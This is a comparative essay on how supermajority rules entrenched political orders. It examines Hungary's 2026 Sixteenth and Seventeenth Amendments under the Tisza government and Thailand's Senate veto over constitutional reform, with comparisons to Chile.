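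Two changes that Fidesz made to the electoral rules after 2010 helped Tisza turn 53 per cent of the vote into 71 per cent of the seats. As Bakó's Verfassungsblog article explains, Fidesz abolished the second round of voting in single-member districts, so a candidate could win without half of the vote, and gave the winners' parties extra votes in the national count.

### Two amendments in four weeks

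Parliament passed the Sixteenth Amendment on 15 June by 135 votes to 50. It limits a prime minister to eight years in office and counts every term since May 1990. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), an article in Magyar Nemzet, a daily close to Fidesz, points out that only Orbán had already served that long. The limit also binds Magyar, as Bayer (2026) notes in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*. Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, reads it as both a gesture of self-restraint and a barrier to Orbán's return. Both descriptions are accurate, but it made Orbán ineligible at once, while Magyar will not reach the limit before 2034.

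The Seventeenth Amendment was much broader. The government published a draft on 22 June, parliament adopted it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, and it took effect on 19 July. At most six of Fidesz's 52 members voted against it. More votes against it would not have changed the result, because the required majority is a share of all 199 members rather than of the votes cast.

| Subject | Before | After the Seventeenth Amendment |
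|---|---|---|
| President of the republic | Sulyok, until 2029 | Term ended; parliament elects a successor for five years at most, or until a new constitution |
| Constitutional Court judges | 12-year terms, no age limit | Nine-year terms, retirement at 70 |
| President of the Constitutional Court | Chosen by parliament | Chosen by the judges for three years |
| Court's review of budget and tax laws | Restricted while public debt was high | Unrestricted |
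| Budget Council | Could veto the budget | No veto |
| Heads of the Curia and the judicial office | President of the republic picked the candidate | President picks from up to three candidates named by judges; parliament still needs two thirds |
| Members of parliament | No limit on service | May not stand again after 12 years or three elections |

Sulyok had five days to sign the amendment that dismissed him. According to Gizińska, the government had announced that it would start proceedings to remove him if he refused. He left office without further resistance.

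The retirement age ended the terms of four of the 15 constitutional judges on 1 September, including the Court's president, Péter Polt, who had joined only the year before. Fidesz counts five, and the fifth is apparently Csaba Hende. The Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi complains in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026) that Hende lost his seat on the Court because he had spent 12 years in parliament.

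In its summary *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), the law firm CMS expects parliament to elect successors to the four retired judges under the existing rules. Tisza can therefore use its two-thirds majority to fill the seats alone, as Fidesz did, with judges who will serve until about 2035.

### Which laws no longer need two thirds

The draft amendment deleted ten of the constitutional provisions that required a cardinal law. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation in Budapest, names nine of them in its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). CMS and Gizińska together confirm that most of these nine are also absent from the final text.

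| Subject | Majority needed since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taxes and the basic rules of the pension system | Ordinary |
| Management of state property | Ordinary |
| Farmland and forests | Ordinary |
| Detailed rules for the central bank and the State Audit Office | Ordinary |
| The authority for freedom of information | Ordinary |
| Investigations by parliamentary committees; rule by decree in emergencies | Ordinary, according to the draft |
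| Elections, citizenship, the courts and the Constitutional Court | Two thirds |
| Judges' part in nominating and recalling the heads of the judiciary | Two thirds (new) |
| The asset recovery office | Two thirds (new) |

Tisza gained almost nothing by ending the two-thirds requirement for tax and pension laws, because it could already pass cardinal laws alone. The change will help a later government with an ordinary majority, which might well be a Fidesz government. Tisza gave up the chance to put its own tax policy into laws that its successors could not repeal without two thirds of the seats, and this is the best evidence that it meant to dismantle the system and not just take it over.

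The last row of the table points the other way. The National Asset Recovery and Protection Office investigates the misuse of public money and takes over the public prosecutor's role in such cases. Its president and vice-presidents need a two-thirds vote and serve six-year terms, so Tisza can choose them alone, and their terms will run past the 2030 election. The constitution guarantees the office's existence, and a cardinal law governs its organisation. An anti-corruption agency needs protection from the government of the day, but Fidesz, whose years in power will supply most of the office's early cases, had no say in who runs it. Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026) reports on a paper in which Fidesz objects that the office has extremely wide powers and that several of its measures are open to only limited challenge.

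The Hungarian Helsinki Committee welcomed the release of taxes, pensions, farmland and state property from supermajority rules, because it regarded them as matters for the government of the day. It was less sure about releasing the information authority, the central bank, the State Audit Office, committee investigations and emergency decrees, because these concern checks on government. In its explanation of the draft, the government did not say why it had chosen these subjects. The Committee wanted to leave the whole list to the new constitution and a longer debate.

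### Did the election give Tisza a mandate for this?

The government argues that voters asked for a change of system when they elected it, and that Fidesz had reshaped the institutions so thoroughly that even a two-thirds majority could not deliver the reforms it had promised. It accused Sulyok of failing to act as guardian of the constitution while Orbán's government violated the rule of law. It could also point to opinion polls in which about 70 per cent supported his removal.

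It is uncertain how much voters had approved in advance. Uitz writes that Tisza campaigned without advocating constitutional reform and that Magyar raised it only at his closing rally. But *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), written by Helsinki Committee staff, reports that the party's programme promised a new constitution. According to the Committee's opinion, Magyar's voters could expect him to remove the officials Fidesz had installed, because he had said so during the campaign, but nobody had mentioned a limit on members of parliament until it appeared in the draft.

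Sulyok made his case to the Venice Commission on 29 May, before the government had published any text. In *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law*, Sulyok (2026) argues that since 1990 Hungarian presidents have answered for breaches of the law but never for their politics, and that nobody had accused him of a breach. Parliament had elected him under rules that no European body had criticised. Those rules had never required agreement between the parties, and only one president since 1990 had been elected with it.

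Sulyok also argues that a term longer than parliament's separates powers over time, and that this matters most when one party holds two thirds of the seats. The general principle is hard to dispute, but it would have been more persuasive from a president who had checked the previous two-thirds majority, which the government says he failed to do. He also cites an apt precedent, a case that the Fidesz government lost at the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending a data protection commissioner's term early when it replaced his office.

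Fidesz calls the amendments political revenge. Hidvéghi objects that they were written for particular people and were mostly retroactive, and says the government could have impeached Sulyok if he had violated any law. The Helsinki Committee responds that the Constitutional Court, which Fidesz had shaped, decides impeachments and has no legal deadline for doing so, so an impeachment might have left the country with a president of uncertain status for a long time.

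Gizińska groups the Committee with Human Rights Watch and the Rule of Law Clinic at Central European University as critics of the removal, and says they all want officials held to account through existing procedures and not through provisions aimed at individuals. The Committee's own opinion is more favourable to the government than that. It argues that an official's protection from dismissal is a means of preserving the rule of law and has no value in itself. Where an official has helped to erode the rule of law, parliament may therefore end his term, provided that it:

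- gives clear and public reasons,
- consults widely beforehand,
- does not harm the official disproportionately, and
- has an independent procedure for choosing the successor.

The Committee takes these conditions from a Venice Commission opinion on Poland of March 2026. In the Committee's view, the government had a good case against Sulyok but presented it badly. The draft cited only a serious loss of public trust in him. The final version, according to Fazekas and her colleagues, referred vaguely to an extraordinary authorisation by the voters. The public had five days to comment, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for legislation. There was no consultation on the Sixteenth Amendment.

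The Committee wanted the government to go further in some respects. It would have ended the terms of all the constitutional judges whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition involvement, because that test is objective and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their rulings, whereas an age limit selects judges only by when they were born. The Committee also thought parliament itself should replace András Varga, the head of the Curia. The amendment instead lets judges start a recall, and Magyar has said that two thirds of them would have to support it before parliament could act. If only 60 per cent did, Tisza's threshold would keep Varga, a Fidesz appointee, in office, and the judges who had signed the petition would have reason to fear retaliation.

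The limit on members of parliament has the weakest justification. It bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election and, according to Magyar Nemzet, nobody from Tisza. It has no effect before 2030, so there was time to debate it along with the new constitution. The Committee doubts that it would satisfy the European Court of Human Rights, which permits restrictions on the right to stand for election only to meet a serious threat to the democratic order. If the aim was to stop parties from reserving safe seats for the same people, the law could have let voters choose among the candidates on a party's list.

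Népszava's *Sulyok Tamás szerint sérti a jogállamiságot az Alaptörvény tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026) reports that Sulyok also warned that his removal would set a precedent for dismissing the heads of other independent institutions. The precedent adds little legally, because any party with 133 votes could already write such a clause. It may matter more politically, since the next party to do so can cite Tisza and easily copy the amendment's one-sentence dismissal of the president. The Committee thinks detailed reasons would have reduced this danger by showing how repairing institutions differs from capturing them.

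### Bakó's alternative

Beáta Bakó made a more radical proposal in May, before either amendment had passed. She would abolish nearly all cardinal laws, including those on parliament and the judiciary. In each of the last five elections, a single party won two thirds of the seats, so in her view the threshold no longer forces anyone to compromise. She expects a proportional electoral system to be better at forcing compromise, because most governments would then be coalitions and even an ordinary law would need the support of several parties.

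She makes exceptions for three subjects:

| Subject | Bakó's safeguard |
|---|---|
| Constitutional Court | Two thirds under a proportional system; otherwise more, for example four fifths |
| Electoral law | Approval by voters in a referendum |
| Powers of local government | Approval by a set share of local or regional governments |

She also thinks the constitution is too easy to amend, and suggests adding a referendum or a separate constitutional assembly to the process. Most of her safeguards have an advantage over a higher threshold in parliament, because a party that wins a landslide controls parliament but does not automatically control a referendum or several hundred town councils.

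The four-fifths rule for the Constitutional Court is riskier. An appointment would need 160 of the 199 votes, so 40 members could block it. In the present parliament Fidesz could block one alone, and would have good reason to, because the judges it has already chosen would keep their majority. Bakó sees the danger and wants rules under which the opposition gains nothing from a boycott, but she does not say what those rules would be.

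### The Venice Commission and the next constitution

The Venice Commission had not published an opinion on the Seventeenth Amendment by early December 2026. Its president, Marta Cartabia, visited Budapest on 2 July, when the timing of the vote was still open, and discussed it with the government, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission President concludes visit to Hungary* (2026). Parliament went ahead with the vote eleven days later. That day, President Sulyok's office announced that the commission had moved his request from its urgent procedure to the ordinary one and planned to consider it in October (Népszava, *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben*, 2026).

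Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026) reports that a delegation came instead in late October to discuss the amendment and the planned constitution. Magyar Nemzet expects an opinion in December, and the Venice Commission (2025) lists a plenary session for 11 and 12 December. The Commission's opinions do not bind governments, and this one will come almost five months after Sulyok left, but it could still influence how the next constitution treats fixed terms and limits on candidates.

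Magyar announced on 2 December that drafting of that constitution would begin. He told an interviewer that it would take at least a year and that Hungary could have a real constitution only if a referendum confirmed it (Infostart's *Bejelentés* (2026)). Two days later the government published a bill on the procedure and invited comments until 15 January. Under the procedure described in Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026), the government writes the draft and a 40-member body comments on it. If the government rejects one of the body's proposals, it must explain why in detail. Parliament's constitutional committee then reviews the text and submits it to parliament. After parliament adopts it, voters decide in a referendum.

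| Who nominates | Members |
|---|---|
| Governing party | 10 |
| Opposition parties in parliament | 6 |
| Parties without a parliamentary group | 4 |
| Civil society organisations | 7 |
| Bar association, National Judicial Council, prosecutor general | 1 each |
| Law faculties and research institutions | 10 |

Tisza nominates only a quarter of this body, and the bill sets no deadline, whereas parliament spent nine days on the constitution in 2011. But the body only advises. Tisza's ministers write the text and its 141 members of parliament can adopt it, so only the referendum gives anyone else the power to stop it. Chilean voters have used that power twice, rejecting both draft constitutions put to them. If Hungarians also vote no, they will keep the 2011 constitution as Tisza has amended it.

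Magyar says the electoral law will have to change in the process, and he expects the next election to take place under the new rules (Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). Because his party benefits most from the present law, changing it will test the party's intentions more severely than the release of tax policy did.

### If Tisza had won 132 seats

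With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have formed a government but could not have passed either amendment without votes from other parties. A strictly proportional system would have given it about 106 seats. The reform Bakó recommends would therefore have left Fidesz's protections in place if it had been in force in April, so a country in Hungary's position has to remove the cardinal laws before or while making large majorities rarer.

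Poland is the nearest comparison. When Donald Tusk's coalition replaced the nationalist Law and Justice party in 2023, it lacked the majority needed to change the constitution. The European Commission released frozen EU funds because of the coalition's plan to restore the rule of law, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, blocked the plan with his veto. Uitz writes that Tusk was still working around presidential vetoes in May 2026. A Hungarian president has less power to block laws, but a Tisza government with 106 seats would also have faced a hostile Court, the cardinal laws and a Budget Council with a veto.

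If the opposition had fallen short of two thirds, it could have sought the missing votes from its rivals. It would have needed only one with 132 seats, but with 106 it would have needed 27, and Fidesz would have set the terms for its support.

In 2021 and 2022, legal scholars debated whether an ordinary majority could set aside rules that take a two-thirds vote to change. An alliance of opposition parties hoped at the time to win the next election, but could hardly expect two thirds of the seats. Fidesz won two thirds again in April 2022, so no government had to decide whether to set the rules aside.

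The case for a break starts with how the rules were made. If entrenched rules deserve respect because they record a broad agreement, a text that one party imposed on the others deserves little. Andrew Arato and Gábor Halmai looked to an inclusive drafting process and a referendum to supply the agreement missing in 2011.

But Fidesz had won its seats in an election and followed the amendment procedure then in force. The constitution also bans referendums on amending it. If parliament held one anyway, the president could refuse to sign the result and the Constitutional Court could annul it. Judges, police officers and tax officials would then have to decide which constitution to obey, and a government that had won narrowly could not be sure which they would choose.

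Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of Hungarian constitutional law, proposed a route that avoids an open break. She argued that an ordinary majority may replace a cardinal law that violates EU law, because EU law takes precedence over national law and national institutions must disregard domestic rules that conflict with it. Her argument became stronger in April 2026, when the Court of Justice held that the EU's founding values, including democracy and the rule of law, create binding obligations for member states. But the route covers only rules that conflict with EU law, which would exclude most of the pension and tax rules Fidesz entrenched. EU law also protects some officials from early dismissal, as the data protection case shows.

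The Helsinki Committee's view of fixed terms might seem to help an ordinary majority as well. If protection from dismissal exists only to serve the rule of law, it is not obvious why overriding it should take 133 members rather than 106. The Committee relies on Polish opinions about bills that Tusk's government drafted without a constitutional majority. Those opinions include the principle that people appointed unconstitutionally cannot claim constitutional protection.

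This principle is hard to apply to Hungary. In Poland, the reformers can say they are enforcing the constitution against appointments that violated it. The Committee concedes that Hungary's constitutional judges were elected legally, because Fidesz had changed the law first. A Hungarian government with 106 seats would have had to act against the constitution's text in the name of the principles the text was supposed to serve.

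Bakó argued in 2022 that the constitution failed mostly because of the people who operated it, above all the constitutional judges, rather than because of its text. She repeated the point in a 2026 article. If she is right, a new government could do much without a new constitution once it had an independent Court. But a government with only an ordinary majority would have needed Fidesz's agreement to elect new judges.

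Any justification for breaking a two-thirds rule would also be available to the next government. If 100 members may set aside such a rule because they consider it self-serving, a future Fidesz majority of 100 could set aside Tisza's asset recovery office on the same grounds. One safeguard would be to accept only changes that reduce the power of the majority making them. This works reasonably well for a party with 141 seats, which gives up some power when it releases tax policy from the two-thirds rule. But a party with 106 seats would gain power from the same change, so the safeguard would forbid the repairs that required breaking the rule.

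## How did Thailand's unelected Senate hold a veto over elected majorities?

Hungary's opposition overcame the two-thirds rule by winning 141 of 199 seats, but no election result could overcome the Thai Senate's veto. An amendment to the 2017 constitution needs the votes of at least a third of the senators, whom the public does not elect. A party that won all 500 seats in the House of Representatives would still have to persuade 67 senators.

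The Senate has had two powers over elected majorities. The first was a vote on who became prime minister, which the constitution granted for only five years to senators the departing military government had picked. The second is a veto over constitutional amendments, which has no end date. Since 2024 this veto has belonged to a new Senate, chosen in a contest where only the candidates could vote.

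### A constitution written after a coup

Thailand's army seized power in May 2014 and governed through a junta called the National Council for Peace and Order. In *Thailand's 2026 Constitutional Referendum*, Tonsakulrungruang (2026) describes how the junta picked trusted lawyers and generals to draft the new constitution and closely monitored their work. He calls the result a tutelary democracy. Its guardians are bodies such as the Constitutional Court and the Election Commission, which the junta had already brought under its influence.

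Voters approved the draft in a 2016 referendum with 61 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 59 per cent, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Constitution, Anyone?* (2026). About 36 per cent of eligible voters therefore supported it. The authorities had suppressed most criticism of the draft and arrested people who spoke against it. Like Chile's 1980 plebiscite, the vote is poor evidence of what people would have chosen after a free debate.

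The constitution also changed after the referendum, according to its preamble in the translation published as Constitute Project's *Thailand 2017* (2017). The junta's legislature had put a second question on the ballot, on whether the Senate should help choose the prime minister, and the drafters revised the text to match the result. The prime minister later took the draft back from the king to alter it again. The king proclaimed the final version on 6 April 2017 without another public vote.

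Like Chile's junta, the generals also wrote the supporting laws before they left. The drafting committee prepared ten, on subjects such as elections, political parties and the Constitutional Court, for the junta's own legislature to pass. Any bill the legislature did not finish within 60 days counted as approved. The period for holding a general election began only when four of these laws were in force.

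### Five years of choosing the prime minister

The first Senate had 250 members. Six seats went automatically to the heads of the army, navy, air force and police, the supreme commander, and the top civil servant at the defence ministry. The junta picked another 194 members from a list drawn up by a committee it had appointed, and the last 50 from 200 names supplied by the Election Commission.

For five years these senators voted with the 500 elected members on who should be prime minister. A candidate needed more than half of all 750 members, or 376 votes, so the number of elected members required depended on how the senators voted:

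| Senators who support the candidate | Elected members needed | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 126 | 25.2% |
| 125 | 251 | 50.2% |
| 50 | 326 | 65.2% |
| 0 | 376 | 75.2% |

A candidate for prime minister whom all the senators opposed needed about three times as many votes from elected members as one they all supported. If the senators had split evenly, a candidate would have needed only an ordinary House majority. In June 2019, 249 of the 250 senators voted for General Prayut Chan-o-cha, who had led the coup, and he stayed on as prime minister.

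The power mattered most after the election of May 2023, when Move Forward, a progressive party, won the most seats and nominated its leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, for prime minister. When parliament voted on 13 July, 311 elected members supported him, well over half the House. One Senate seat was vacant, so he needed 375 of 749 votes, including at least 64 from senators. Only 13 senators voted for him, which left him with 324 votes, 51 short. Another 34 voted against him, and the remaining 202 abstained or stayed away, which had the same effect as voting against him.

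Many senators objected to Move Forward's plan to soften the law against insulting the monarchy. Their objection may have been sincere, but 311 elected members voted to make Pita prime minister despite the plan.

The vote also broke up Pita's alliance. Pheu Thai, the second-largest party, left it and formed a government with parties friendlier to the establishment (Srisa-nga, 2026, *Will Thailand become more democratic after the vote?*). The Constitutional Court later dissolved Move Forward and banned Pita from politics. The senators' power to vote on the prime minister expired in 2024, but Pheu Thai was still leading the government in August 2025.

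### The one-third rule

Section 256 of the constitution sets out how to amend it. The House and Senate sit together, and a bill has to pass three readings. With 500 elected members and the present 200 senators, the requirements are as follows:

| Stage | Votes needed from the whole parliament | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | At least half of all members (350) | At least a third of senators (67) |
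| Second reading | Majority of votes cast | None |
| Third reading | More than half of all members (351) | At least a third of senators (67) and 20% of opposition members |
| Referendum, for some subjects | None | Approval by voters |

Changes to the chapters on general provisions, the monarchy and constitutional amendment require a referendum. So do changes to the powers of the courts and independent agencies, or to the qualifications for public office. Before the king signs an amendment, a tenth of the members of either chamber can ask the Constitutional Court to check whether it needed a referendum or would change the form of the state, which the constitution forbids.

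A bill needs the votes of a third of the senators, so 134 of the 200 must withhold their votes to stop it. Those 134 make up only 19 per cent of parliament. A bill could have the support of all 500 elected members and 66 senators, or 81 per cent of parliament, and still fail. In Chile in 1990 the appointed senators raised the share of elected votes that a reform needed, whereas a united Thai Senate can block a reform that every elected member supports.

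The 20 per cent rule for the opposition applies to all parties without a minister, a speaker or a deputy speaker, so if these parties have 200 members between them, 40 must agree. It benefits whichever parties lose the election, so a party that expects to lose sometimes has a reason to accept it. It is therefore much closer to a veil-of-ignorance rule than the Senate's quota, which always favours the same chamber.

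The Thai drafters avoided the initial mistake of Chile's drafters, who had protected the amendment chapter less well than the chapters it was meant to protect. Removing Thailand's one-third rule itself requires the votes of a third of the senators, and then a referendum.

### A Senate chosen by its own candidates

The appointed senators' terms ended in 2024. Their 200 successors came from 20 occupational and social groups, such as farmers, lawyers and women. According to CSIS's *Thailand’s Revolving Senate*, about 46,000 people applied, less than one per cent of the population. The applicants then voted among themselves in district, provincial and national rounds.

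Candidates linked to Bhumjaithai, a conservative party from the earlier military-backed government, won 123 seats. The "New Breed", a liberal group that wanted to rewrite the constitution, won fewer than 40. The method was supposed to produce a chamber of experts free of party ties, but a party could influence the result by organising a few thousand applicants, instead of persuading millions of people as it would in a national election.

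| | Senate of 2019 | Senate of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 250 | 200 |
| Who chose them | The junta | The applicants themselves |
| Vote on the prime minister | Yes | No |
| Senators needed for an amendment | 84 | 67 |
| Senators needed to block one | 167 | 134 |

The new Senate also kept the power to approve Constitutional Court judges and members of the independent agencies. On 23 June 2026 it confirmed Jakkrapong Wiwatwanit as a judge by 140 votes to 17, although New Breed senators doubted he had the right expertise (Thai PBS, 2026). As in Pinochet's Chile, the bodies that can stop a reform help choose one another's members.

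### Three drafts and one successful amendment

On 15 October 2025 parliament held a first reading of three drafts that would open the way to a new constitution. The Nation's *Bhumjaithai and People’s Party amendment clears first reading* (2025) gives the results. The People's Party is the successor to Move Forward.

| Draft | Elected members in favour | Senators in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
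| Bhumjaithai | 468 | 161 | 629 | Passed |
| People's Party | 460 | 108 | 568 | Passed |
| Pheu Thai | 461 | 60 | 521 | Failed |

The Nation says all 521 votes for Pheu Thai's draft came from elected members, but the House has only 500 seats, so this must be the total for both chambers. Pheu Thai's draft therefore had about one more elected supporter than the People's Party's. Elected members voted almost the same way on all three drafts, so the senators decided which survived. Pheu Thai's draft won the votes of 74 per cent of parliament but failed because it had seven fewer senators than it needed.

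The 123 senators linked to Bhumjaithai could not have blocked a bill by themselves, because blocking required 134 votes. But they needed only eleven allies, while supporters of a bill they disliked had to win over 67 of the 77 other senators.

Very few attempts to amend Thailand's constitution have succeeded. Fulcrum's *Why Thailand’s Constitutional Reform May Stall*, by the political scientist Purawich Watanasukh, counts 26 attempts between 2020 and 2022 and two more in 2025. Only one of the 28 passed, a 2021 change to the electoral system that the ruling party supported. Some of the others might have failed under a less demanding rule too, and the count treats the three drafts of October 2025 as a single attempt. Even so, the success rate was far lower than for Chile's presidents, who got 17 of their 40 amendment bills through Congress.

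### Why a new constitution takes three referendums

The constitution has rules for amendments but none for replacing the whole text, so the Constitutional Court has supplied them. In 2021 it ruled that parliament could start the process only after voters had agreed in principle, and that voters would also have to approve the finished draft. On 10 September 2025 it voted six to one to require a third referendum, as The Nation's *Charter court rules three referendums required for constitutional amendment* (2025) reports. The court also ruled that parliament could not let the public elect the drafters directly.

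Combined with Section 256, these rulings produce a long sequence:

1. Voters agree that there should be a new constitution.
2. Parliament amends the present one to set up a drafting procedure. This needs the votes of a third of the senators.
3. Voters approve that amendment. If parliament has it ready in time, this vote can take place on the same day as the first.
4. The drafting body writes the new constitution.
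5. Voters accept or reject it.

The Court reasoned that the people had approved the constitution in 2016, including its lack of a procedure for replacing it, so they had to say in another referendum that they wanted back the power to replace it. In the Verfassungsblog article, the legal scholar Lasse Schuldt doubts that they ever gave up that power, since they voted in 2016 under military rule with little free debate. His objection is strong, particularly because the drafters kept changing the text after the vote.

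Thailand's referendums add to the Senate's veto instead of replacing it. Voters can reject a new constitution at any of three referendums, but they cannot use a referendum to override the senators. There is still a case for asking voters before politicians replace an entire constitution, which Hungary's parliament did in 2011 without a referendum.

### The senators' case for their veto

The two surviving drafts went to a joint committee. Its majority proposed that parliament could send the finished constitution to the voters by a simple majority of all its members, without requiring a minimum number of senators to vote in favor. Bhumjaithai had agreed to this in committee. The party governed without a majority after signing a pact on constitutional reform with the People's Party, which stayed out of the coalition.

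Thairath's *Debate Over Constitution Amendment* (2025) records Parliament's 11 December 2025 debate on the clause. Senator Phisit Apiwatnapong compared the House to an accelerator and the Senate to a brake. He said that two or three parties with more than 350 votes between them could otherwise rewrite the constitution for their own benefit, and that a constitution should be harder to change than an ordinary law. He also argued that the quota protects minorities and that Constitutional Court rulings required it.

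Other senators defended the chamber's independence. Ratchanikorn Thongthip said that its members come from expert groups and, unlike elected members, do not have to follow a party line. Pinyaphat Sansaneewichin pointed out that senators may serve only one term in their lives, so they have no power of their own to preserve.

Phisit's warning about a few parties rewriting the rules is serious, because Fidesz did that. It would be a good reason not to let a simple majority make every future amendment. It applies less well to the clause under debate, because the draft would still have gone to a referendum, where voters could have rejected it. The point about the Court is weaker still, because the Court's rulings interpret the existing constitution, and parliament was discussing whether to change it.

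The claim that the senators are independent is the hardest to accept. The Senate is a useful check on political parties only if those parties do not control it, and more than 60 per cent of the senators had links to the party then in government. The one-term limit removes a senator's personal interest in re-election, but not the interests of the party that helped him win. Senator Nantana Nantawaropas of the New Breed told her colleagues that they could not legitimately act as representatives because the people had not elected them.

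Elected members mostly replied that every vote in parliament should count equally. Senator Prateuang Montri then asked whether they expected any senators' votes at the third reading if they went on like this. His question shows how the veto could influence a bill well before the final vote.

The second reading needs only a majority of the votes cast. The senators could not reach that alone, and Bhumjaithai supplied the votes they lacked. According to The Nation's *People’s Party presses Bhumjaithai over ‘broken’ charter pact on Senate veto* (2025), the government whips had told coalition members to support the committee, but the vote changed on the floor at the last minute and parliament restored the one-third rule. People's Party leader Natthaphong Ruengpanyawut said his party could not accept the bill in that form. The prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul of Bhumjaithai, then dissolved parliament,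 and the bill never reached a third reading. Only a motion to hold the first referendum, passed at the same sitting, remained.

### The referendum of February 2026

Voters answered the first of the three questions on 8 February 2026, the same day as a general election. The ballot asked only whether there should be a new constitution, with no draft to consider. VTV's *Thailand announces results of constitutional amendment referendum* (2026) gives the official result as 58.64 per cent in favour, 30.46 per cent against, 8.34 per cent blank and 2.56 per cent spoiled. About 66 per cent of those who chose yes or no said yes.

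Tonsakulrungruang considers this an impressive result because the Election Commission did little to help. It did not allow advance voting in the referendum, as it had in the election, and at first it told parties not to discuss the question. He also complains that its leaflet warned voters that a new constitution would cost more than an amendment and might cause conflict. Verfassungsblog points out that the same leaflet described the 2016 referendum as neither free nor fair, which supporters of a new constitution could cite.

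The referendum does not oblige parliament to do anything. On the same day, voters made Bhumjaithai the largest party in the House, with 192 seats. Voters could consistently support both the referendum and Bhumjaithai, since most major parties, including Bhumjaithai, had recommended a yes vote. But Fulcrum doubts that Bhumjaithai is very committed to a thorough rewrite of the constitution. Because the party has influence in both chambers, the one-third rule now restrains its rivals much more than it restrains Bhumjaithai.

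### What would replace the one-third rule?

Thairath's *Mark Unites Coalition to Propose Two Constitutional Amendment Drafts* (2026) reports that the Democrat Party announced two draft constitutional amendments on 29 May 2026. The first would create a 100-member assembly to write a constitution within 240 days. Each province would nominate three candidates, the House would choose 80 members from them, and the other 20 would be judges and academics. The second draft would let three fifths of parliament pass any future amendment, without separate quotas for senators or the opposition.

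| Rule | Votes needed out of 700 | Elected members needed if every senator is opposed | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 351, including 67 senators | Impossible | 134 senators |
| Three fifths of parliament | 420 | 420 (84%) | 281 members |
| More than half of parliament | 351 | 351 (70%) | 350 members |

The three-fifths rule would end the Senate's separate veto, though elected members would need to be nearly unanimous to overcome a united Senate. It would also leave Bhumjaithai in a strong position. If all 123 senators linked to the party voted with its 192 House members, which is uncertain, they would have 315 votes, more than the 281 needed to block. Under a simple majority, the same group would be 35 votes short of blocking. Changing the threshold alone may therefore achieve little while the same people hold the seats.

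On 12 June, a campaign network called Con For All began collecting 50,000 signatures for a draft under which the public would elect the whole assembly, the news site Prachatai (2026) reports. The Democrats had assumed that the Court's 2025 ruling prohibited this. But later that month, according to Prachatai, a parliamentary committee on political development reported that three of the judges had told it privately that the public could elect the assembly, as long as it did not elect the smaller committee that would write the text. These remarks do not bind the Court, so a bill that relied on them could still fail there.

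On 22 June the chief government whip said he was willing to delay debate on the other drafts until the citizens' version was ready, and insisted that Bhumjaithai was serious about reform. He planned to consult the other whips first, according to Thai PBS. It is unclear whether parliament has voted on any of the drafts since then. Any draft will need the votes of 67 senators to pass its first reading.

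### The vote-rigging cases

Court cases over the 2024 selection might change the Senate before any amendment does. On 14 September 2026 the Election Commission ruled on allegations that candidates had colluded to rig the selection, and 77 people now face charges (Kim, 2026, *Election Commission Rules on Senate Collusion*). Within days the Supreme Court accepted a petition from a group of reserve senators, who are next in line for seats (Srisuk, 2026, *Thailand's Supreme Court Accepts Reserve Senators' Challenge*).

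On 4 November the Supreme Court also agreed to hear three cases about whether certain senators had been qualified to stand. The Commission had already ruled that they were qualified, and it voted five to two to ask the Constitutional Court to declare its decisions final. According to the news site The Thaiger (2026), the two dissenting commissioners argued that the Constitutional Court had no authority over the Supreme Court's work.

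The Constitutional Court agreed with them and unanimously refused the petition on 25 November, so the three cases continue. According to The Thaiger, the court did not decide whether the senators were qualified. Judges appointed through a captured process do not always protect it, as Chile's Constitutional Tribunal also showed before the 1988 plebiscite.

Earlier that month the same judges had unanimously rejected a petition accusing Anutin and others of interfering in the Senate selection, because they found the evidence unclear. The petitioner had asked two of them to stand aside. One was Jakkrapong, whom the Senate had confirmed in June, but the Court found no legal ground for him to withdraw, The Thaiger reports. The petition was weak, since it accused ten parties, including the heads of two other courts, of trying to overthrow the system of government. Even so, Jakkrapong was helping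 to decide a case about how the senators who had confirmed him got their seats.

The charges may not succeed. But if the courts remove senators, people from the reserve list would replace them, and a bill that fails today could pass without any change to the one-third rule. In October 2025, seven more votes from senators would have saved Pheu Thai's draft.

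## Did the thresholds themselves preserve these orders?

Pheu Thai's draft failed because it lacked those seven votes, but the order that Thailand's generals built has also relied on friendly courts and the possibility of another coup to survive since 2017. Chile's and Hungary's voting rules also worked alongside other sources of power, such as an army, a loyal electorate or a favourable electoral law. Some of these might have preserved the old order without any supermajority threshold.

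### What would count as evidence

A threshold clearly mattered if most elected members supported a proposal, it failed because it missed the required number of votes, and nothing else would have stopped it. The last condition is hard to be sure of. Nobody knows, for example, whether Pinochet's army would have tolerated a reform in 1995 that let the president dismiss its commanders.

| Country and period | Nearest thing to a failure on the count | What else protected the old order | Did the threshold decide the outcome? |
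|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1990–2005 | Frei's reform package, withdrawn | Pinochet's army, the electoral law, the government's own caution | Partly |
| Chile, 2005–2022 | Bachelet's new constitution, about 14 deputies short | The right's voters, the Constitutional Tribunal | Probably |
| Hungary, 2010–2026 | None | Fidesz's majority, its electoral law, its control of jobs and public money | Untested |
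| Thailand, since 2019 | Pita, 51 votes short; Pheu Thai's draft, seven senators short | The Constitutional Court, the Election Commission, the risk of a coup | In each vote, but not for the order as a whole |

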